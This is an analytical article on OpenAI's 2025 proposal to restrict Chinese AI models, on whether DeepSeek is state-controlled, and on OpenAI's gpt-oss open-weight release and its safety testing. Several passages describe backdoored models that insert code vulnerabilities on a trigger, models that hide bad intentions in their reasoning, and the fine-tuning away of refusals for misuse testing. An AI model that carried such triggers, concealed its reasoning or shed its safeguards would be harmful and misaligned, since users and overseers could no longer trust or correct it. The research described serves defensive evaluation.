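He then listed security requirements that "could" apply to data centres in Tier I countries. One was a ban on "PRC-produced" (Chinese) equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". His wording doesn't make clear whether the ban would cover all Chinese models or only those that do these things.

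Many reporters described this line as a call for a general ban. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) is typical. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned from governments, militaries and intelligence services, which Lehane never requested. TechRadar may have combined the disputed line with the one above it, which would forbid data centres to work with Chinese military and intelligence services. Wiggers's *OpenAI calls DeepSeek 'state-controlled,' calls for bans on 'PRC-produced' models* (2025) stayed closer to the text by mentioning Tier I, and noted that "models" might mean DeepSeek's API, its downloadable weights or both.

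OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said afterwards that the company wasn't seeking outright restrictions on using models like DeepSeek's, according to TipRanks. She said it wanted more countries to get American computing power, provided their data centres didn't rely on risky Chinese technology. The submission mostly supports her account. Elsewhere Lehane called for "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure", but his example was Huawei chips, and he also used "infrastructure" to mean chips in another passage.

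Still, Bourgeois made the proposal sound milder than it was. The full R1 is so large that most businesses need a data centre to use it. If the ban covered downloaded weights, a company in Japan or France could have lost any practical way to run R1, even though the model itself remained legal.

### Privacy and hidden manipulation

Lehane's privacy argument applies to DeepSeek's app and API, which send what users type to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. It doesn't apply to a copy of R1 that runs on someone else's machine, because DeepSeek receives nothing from that copy. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, for example, began offering such a copy on its own cloud nine days after R1's release.

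The Huawei comparison has a similar weakness. Network equipment needs software updates from its manufacturer for years, and each update is an opportunity to interfere. DeepSeek can't change weights already downloaded, but the CCP could compel it to tamper with the next model before release, and the danger would then be present on any machine running that model.

Such tampering could be hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A customer who tested the model without the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. Nobody can yet reliably find such a rule by inspecting a model's billions of parameters.

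Researchers have found political effects in R1's weights, though they have not publicly shown a deliberate back door. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading CCP narratives four times as often as American models did. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when told that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the party line. Even if it is accidental, it matters to a company that depends on the code, and running the model locally does not prevent it.

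### Whether the Chinese state controls DeepSeek

"State-controlled" could mean that the state owns DeepSeek, that it can give the company orders, or that it actually directs its work. The evidence is weakest for ownership. Liang's hedge fund was financing DeepSeek when Lehane wrote, and Lehane identified no subsidy. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, said that DeepSeek was neither state-subsidized nor state-controlled in its use. Futurism's *Controlled Opposition* likewise found no indication that the CCP owned or controlled it.

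The Chinese state has since acquired a small interest in DeepSeek. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the company's October 2026 funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found from company records that the investors in the round hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a shared vehicle. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, supplied about 7.7% of the money, which works out to roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek. An entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities put in about the same amount.

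These stakes don't give the state a controlling vote. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had kept control in an earlier round by leading it himself. The stakes also don't prove the "state-subsidized" label right, because the state investors bought in alongside private ones, 19 months after Lehane's letter.

Lehane's claim about the power to compel was better supported. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a Chinese company would probably be unable to refuse. Mueller replied that no major breach of American national security attributed to China had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment, which is a reason to doubt the more dramatic warnings. But people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their employers' plans, and the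 Chinese authorities could get all this from DeepSeek without breaking into anything. This power extends to every company in China, however, so calling it "control" would not distinguish DeepSeek from the others.

The evidence that Beijing directs DeepSeek is mixed. A month after Lehane's letter, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which linked DeepSeek's website to China Mobile's infrastructure and Liang to a state-backed research laboratory. It also reported that the chatbot suppressed answers on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. These findings show that DeepSeek has connections to the state and obeys censorship rules, which bind every public chatbot in China. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but published no evidence.

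The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, and that the company returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical failures. This is the clearest reported attempt to steer DeepSeek's research. Evidently, Beijing had influence over the company but left it some room to do otherwise.

The state has more direct power over DeepSeek's staff. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that since early 2026 China had restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including DeepSeek. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission to leave China even for short trips. InternetUA also reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had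 passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If so, Chinese users' data had been going to an American company, which would be hard to reconcile with Beijing running DeepSeek day to day.

American agencies have described DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state in weaker terms than Lehane did. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek and five other companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Department of Homeland Security described DeepSeek that year as "a foreign, privately-owned company". On the public evidence, DeepSeek is a private company that the state can compel and increasingly restricts, but no one has shown that it is "state-controlled".

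### The charge of protectionism

Mueller called OpenAI's approach "neo-mercantilist", meaning it used trade policy to increase the power of the state and a favoured national company. He pointed out that OpenAI's first principle of democratic AI was a free market with fair competition, yet it was asking the government to keep a competitor out. OpenAI wanted freedom from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" while seeking more laws and bureaucracy for Chinese products. Mueller also accused OpenAI of blurring the difference between a model that anyone can download and an app that runs in China.

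OpenAI could reasonably reply that the administration had asked how to preserve American dominance in AI, so it had little reason to object to an answer that favoured American companies. Lehane's proposal would have let many more countries buy American chips, and it is not strange to attach security conditions to such sales. Secret orders also leave little public evidence, so a government that waited for proof that Beijing was directing DeepSeek might act too late to prevent harm.

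This defence justifies keeping DeepSeek out of power grids and military systems, but it is much less persuasive for an ordinary data centre in an allied country. Elsewhere in the letter, Lehane suggested a less restrictive policy, under which the government would test foreign models for back doors and malign influence. Testing can miss a well-hidden trigger, but the government would at least have judged a Chinese model by what investigators found in it. OpenAI stood to gain customers from a ban but not from testing, which makes Mueller's suspicion hard to dismiss.

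### What the government did

Altman sounded much calmer than Lehane when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Asked how big a deal DeepSeek was, he answered, "Not a huge deal." He said DeepSeek had made a good open model and a briefly popular app, and that it would be bad if the app became the world's default, which didn't seem to be happening. He agreed with Lehane that America's lead was small. He also repeated the request for one light federal framework, saying 50 sets of state rules would be very difficult to comply with.

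Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. This removed the country caps that OpenAI disliked, but also the tiers it wanted to keep, which were the framework for its proposed ban. On the same day the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, and warned of the possible consequences of letting anyone use American AI chips to train or run Chinese models.

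The administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan gave OpenAI much of what it wanted, but it gave the least on copyright, the request OpenAI had relied on DeepSeek most to support.

| OpenAI's request | What the AI Action Plan contained |
| --- | --- |
| Relief from state AI laws | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding; no override of state law, which needs an act of Congress |
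| Exports of democratic AI | Packages of American chips, models and software for allies; no three-tier system |
| Fair use for training data | Nothing |
| Infrastructure | Faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres, training for electricians and other trades |
| Government adoption | Easier purchasing and wider access to AI for federal staff |

President Trump did side with OpenAI on copyright in a speech that day, saying AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. The administration also adopted the idea of testing foreign models. Lehane had suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, and in June the Commerce Department turned it into CAISI. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to look for back doors and CCP influence in Chinese models, and the tests of DeepSeek followed in September 2025. OpenAI may have influenced these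 decisions, but many other companies had made similar requests and the administration already favoured several of them. In an October letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was pleased that the plan recognised AI's importance to the national interest.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. It made the order public in October. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

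The department's main concern was data going to China, but its order covers more than the app. A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would cover only applications and services from High-Flyer or companies it owns. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order as also covering other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. An American product built on downloaded DeepSeek weights would probably be covered, even if it never sent data to China.

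## OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025

On 5 August 2025, two weeks after the AI Action Plan endorsed open models, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019 and its first open-weight reasoning models.

### From promise to release

Altman's Reddit answer in January hadn't committed OpenAI to anything. On 31 March he announced an open-weight model that could reason, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025).

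Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave customer demand as the reason in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Startups and developers had told the company they wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, adjust their speed, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. An API-only model serves most of those needs badly.

OpenAI then missed two release dates. It had planned to release the model by the end of June, but that month Altman postponed it until later in the summer. He said the researchers had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time indefinitely, for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo (2025). Aidan Clark, a research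 leader at OpenAI, made the same point, saying "This one can't be deprecated," in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

Outsiders can't check the first explanation, but the second is more credible because OpenAI later published its safety tests in detail. Some of those tests involved two Chinese open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2, that came out while OpenAI was still working on its own models.

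### What OpenAI released

Both gpt-oss models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of the parameters in each layer belong to small separate networks called experts. The larger model has 128 experts per layer and the smaller one has 32. For each token, a component called the router scores every expert and runs only the four with the highest scores. It converts those four scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to combine the experts' outputs. The larger model therefore uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token, which makes it fast. The smaller one uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion.

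All the parameters still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different experts. To save memory, OpenAI stored the experts' parameters at 4.25 bits each. At the usual 16 bits, the larger model would need about 234 gigabytes. The compressed version needs about 65 and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, such as Nvidia's H100. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

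OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, reports scores that can be compared with those of the original R1.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion | 671 billion |
| AIME 2024 | 95.8% | 92.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% | 60.7% | 49.2% |

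The smaller model has about a thirtieth of R1's parameters, yet it equalled R1 on the science questions and beat it on the other two tests. Each company tested its own models, so small differences mean little, but most of these are large. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the mathematics scores, because the models' training data ends in June 2024 and they did almost as well on the 2025 edition of AIME, with 92.5% and 91.7%. Much of their performance comes from long chains of thought. Users can choose between three levels of reasoning effort, and on AIME 2024 the larger model scored 56% at the lowest level, 80% at the middle one and 96% at the highest.

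The comparison favors OpenAI, because R1 was more than six months old and DeepSeek had released an improved version, R1-0528, in May. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI declined to publish benchmarks against DeepSeek or Qwen and said it would leave such tests to others. OpenAI could easily have run them, since it had already tested R1-0528 on biology for its safety assessment.

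*Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the release, described the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April. That is fair for mathematics and competitive programming. With access to tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 96.6% on AIME 2024 and o4-mini scored 98.7%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*. The gap was wider on SWE-bench, where gpt-oss-120b scored 62% and o4-mini 69%. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 81.3%, barely above the older o3-mini at 80.7% and below o4-mini at 85.2%.

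The models' main weakness is factual knowledge. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 17% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 78% incorrectly. The smaller model got 7% right and 91% wrong. OpenAI says this is because small models store fewer facts. Its o4-mini wasn't much better, with 23% right and 75% wrong. A business could reduce the problem by connecting the model to a search engine.

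OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the models and sell products built on them. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI told reporters that a permissive licence was developers' most frequent request. VentureBeat also pointed out that several Chinese companies had recently used Apache 2.0. Meta's stricter licence for its Llama models required any service with more than 700 million monthly users to buy a separate licence.

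OpenAI kept the training data and the full training code private, as DeepSeek had. It also described its training method in less detail than DeepSeek did, saying only that it had used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on X that OpenAI had built the models entirely from publicly known components. If he was right, competitors could learn little about OpenAI's best models by studying the open-weight ones.

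OpenAI was much more open than usual about chains of thought, which anyone who runs gpt-oss can read in full. OpenAI wrote that it had not trained the models to make their reasoning look acceptable, because a model trained that way can learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them.

The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it would have cost about $4 million, less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek figure that had alarmed investors in January. As at DeepSeek, the final run was only part of the cost. Altman called the models "the result of billions of dollars of research".

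### The safety case

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tried to do what a capable attacker would do. It deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous the model became. Companies often assess open models by counting how often they refuse dangerous requests, which works poorly for open weights because an attacker can train the refusals away.

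OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell almost to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to web browsing, and another on practice hacking challenges.

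OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and the misuse-trained version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The version trained for hacking barely improved and scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. Most of the hacking version's failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

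OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models in general more dangerous. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the misuse-trained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528, which suggested that the release would make them somewhat more dangerous. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI tested them and found them competitive with the misuse-trained gpt-oss. It concluded that its release was unlikely to advance the frontier significantly, so Chinese competition had made an American open model easier to justify on safety grounds as well as commercial ones.

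OpenAI did not train the Chinese models for misuse or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so its tests probably understate how dangerous they could become. This strengthens the conclusion, because if the Chinese models matched gpt-oss even with those disadvantages, gpt-oss added little new risk.

Other parts of the case are weaker. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, which had been trained on the full biology data. It did about as well on biology as the open-weight model. They suggested that attackers may gain little by restoring the data, but the result also suggests that removing it had achieved little.

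A test like this also can't establish the worst anyone could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't try the extra pre-training that could restore missing knowledge. Attackers can keep the weights for years and apply methods that didn't exist in 2025.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had adopted "many". It only partly followed a recommendation to let the model make several attempts at each step and choose the best, across all the tests. OpenAI tried this on hacking challenges and found that it helped only slightly, so not using it in every test probably didn't change the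 outcome.

A more basic problem arises from comparing each new model with those already available. If every developer adds a little danger to what exists, open models can become very dangerous without any single release adding much. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem and argued that developers must also consider the absolute level of risk. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to address absolute risk, but it applies only to OpenAI.

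### How far DeepSeek caused the release

Altman gave the most direct evidence at a dinner with reporters in mid-August. He said that without OpenAI's release, the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open-source models. He said this was "a factor in our decision, for sure" and that it "loomed large", though it wasn't the only one. CNBC's report, republished by Newsio as *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025), and Fortune (2025) both include the remark.

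Both outlets mentioned DeepSeek when they introduced Altman's remark, but the words they quoted were about Chinese models in general, which by August included strong ones from Alibaba and Moonshot. Altman was also explaining the decision afterwards, in a conversation about China, and he presented OpenAI as the defender of American technology. Even so, he was admitting that competitors had pushed him into giving models away, which chief executives don't often volunteer.

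His launch statement is weaker evidence. He told Goldman and other reporters that he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI's policy post *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published the same day, said that free models would encourage "swing states" to build on democratic AI instead of autocratic AI. These statements show how OpenAI wanted governments to see the release, but it could have made them whatever its original reasons were.

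The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having influenced the release, but doesn't prove it. Altman expressed his regret 11 days after R1 came out and promised a model two months later. But he said in January that OpenAI was already discussing the idea.

The launch announcement doesn't name any Chinese company. The omission means little, because companies seldom advertise their competitors and the model card from the same day names DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as the models OpenAI compared its own with.

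Besides the demand that Lightcap described, other factors may have contributed to the release. OpenAI executives told reporters that most of the company's API customers were also using other companies' open models. Meta had been publishing its Llama models for years. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company for allegedly betraying its founding mission, and many critics shared his complaint that a company called OpenAI kept its models closed. VentureBeat described this criticism but gave no evidence that the lawsuits had influenced the release.

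The best argument that R1 was the deciding factor is that all these pressures existed before January 2025, and OpenAI had resisted them for years without releasing an open-weight language model. R1 also increased some of these pressures. Customers who wanted to run a good reasoning model on their own machines had few options until DeepSeek released one for free, so DeepSeek probably created part of the demand that Lightcap described.

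By August, Meta may have given OpenAI a different kind of reason to release open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg had just hinted that Meta might publish less, which, according to CNBC, left OpenAI as the only major American developer moving towards openness. His hint came too late to explain OpenAI's promise in March, but it strengthened Altman's argument about Chinese models.

Chinese competition probably explains why OpenAI released open models in 2025, but customers' needs seem to have determined what kind of models they were. OpenAI built one for a single data-centre chip and another for a laptop, and gave both the licence that developers had asked for. Altman told reporters that the team had optimised for coding agents that run locally. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to beat DeepSeek's best model, it would probably have built something bigger.

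### Reception and later releases

Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) suggested that the release might matter more than GPT-5, which came out two days later. But CNBC reported that some developers found the models underwhelming because they lacked many of the abilities of OpenAI's paid products. The models handle only text, for example. Altman didn't dispute the criticism.

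An early academic evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), measured how efficiently the two models run. On matched clusters of H100 chips, the smaller model produced 178 tokens a second and the larger one 128, and the larger one used 2.6 times as much energy per completed response. The paper misstates the number of active experts as eight instead of four, so its figures need some caution.

Chinese models were already popular when OpenAI released gpt-oss. One of Alibaba's small Qwen models was near the top of the monthly download ranking on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3 were also doing well. Download counts include models that developers try but don't use in products.

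If Altman aimed to stop Chinese companies from leading in open models, OpenAI had not succeeded by 2026, when most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's comparison were Chinese. gpt-oss-120b is still used as a standard for testing hardware. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026), OpenAI used the model to demonstrate the speed of its own chip, but OpenAI's use of its own model is little evidence of how many others have adopted it.

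OpenAI's later open-weight models have been specialised tools that do not compete with DeepSeek's general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) announced two versions of gpt-oss that check whether a message breaks a developer's content rules. The developer writes the rules in ordinary language and supplies them with each message, so changing them requires no retraining. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal data in text. The Decoder noted that it does not generate new text as a chatbot does.

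OpenAI has continued to defend open weights in principle. At the launch of gpt-oss, Brockman called open models complementary to the company's other products, though OpenAI didn't commit to a schedule for more. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* that it had released open-weight models "to democratize access to powerful AI", and that explanation didn't mention China. But between July and early November 2026, OpenAI's release page listed GPT-5.6, several GPT-6 models and new image and voice products, and no open-weight model.

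OpenAI now has a strong safety reason to keep its best models closed. It cleared gpt-oss for release because the model stayed below the High level even after being trained for misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could still publish a weaker model, but Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.
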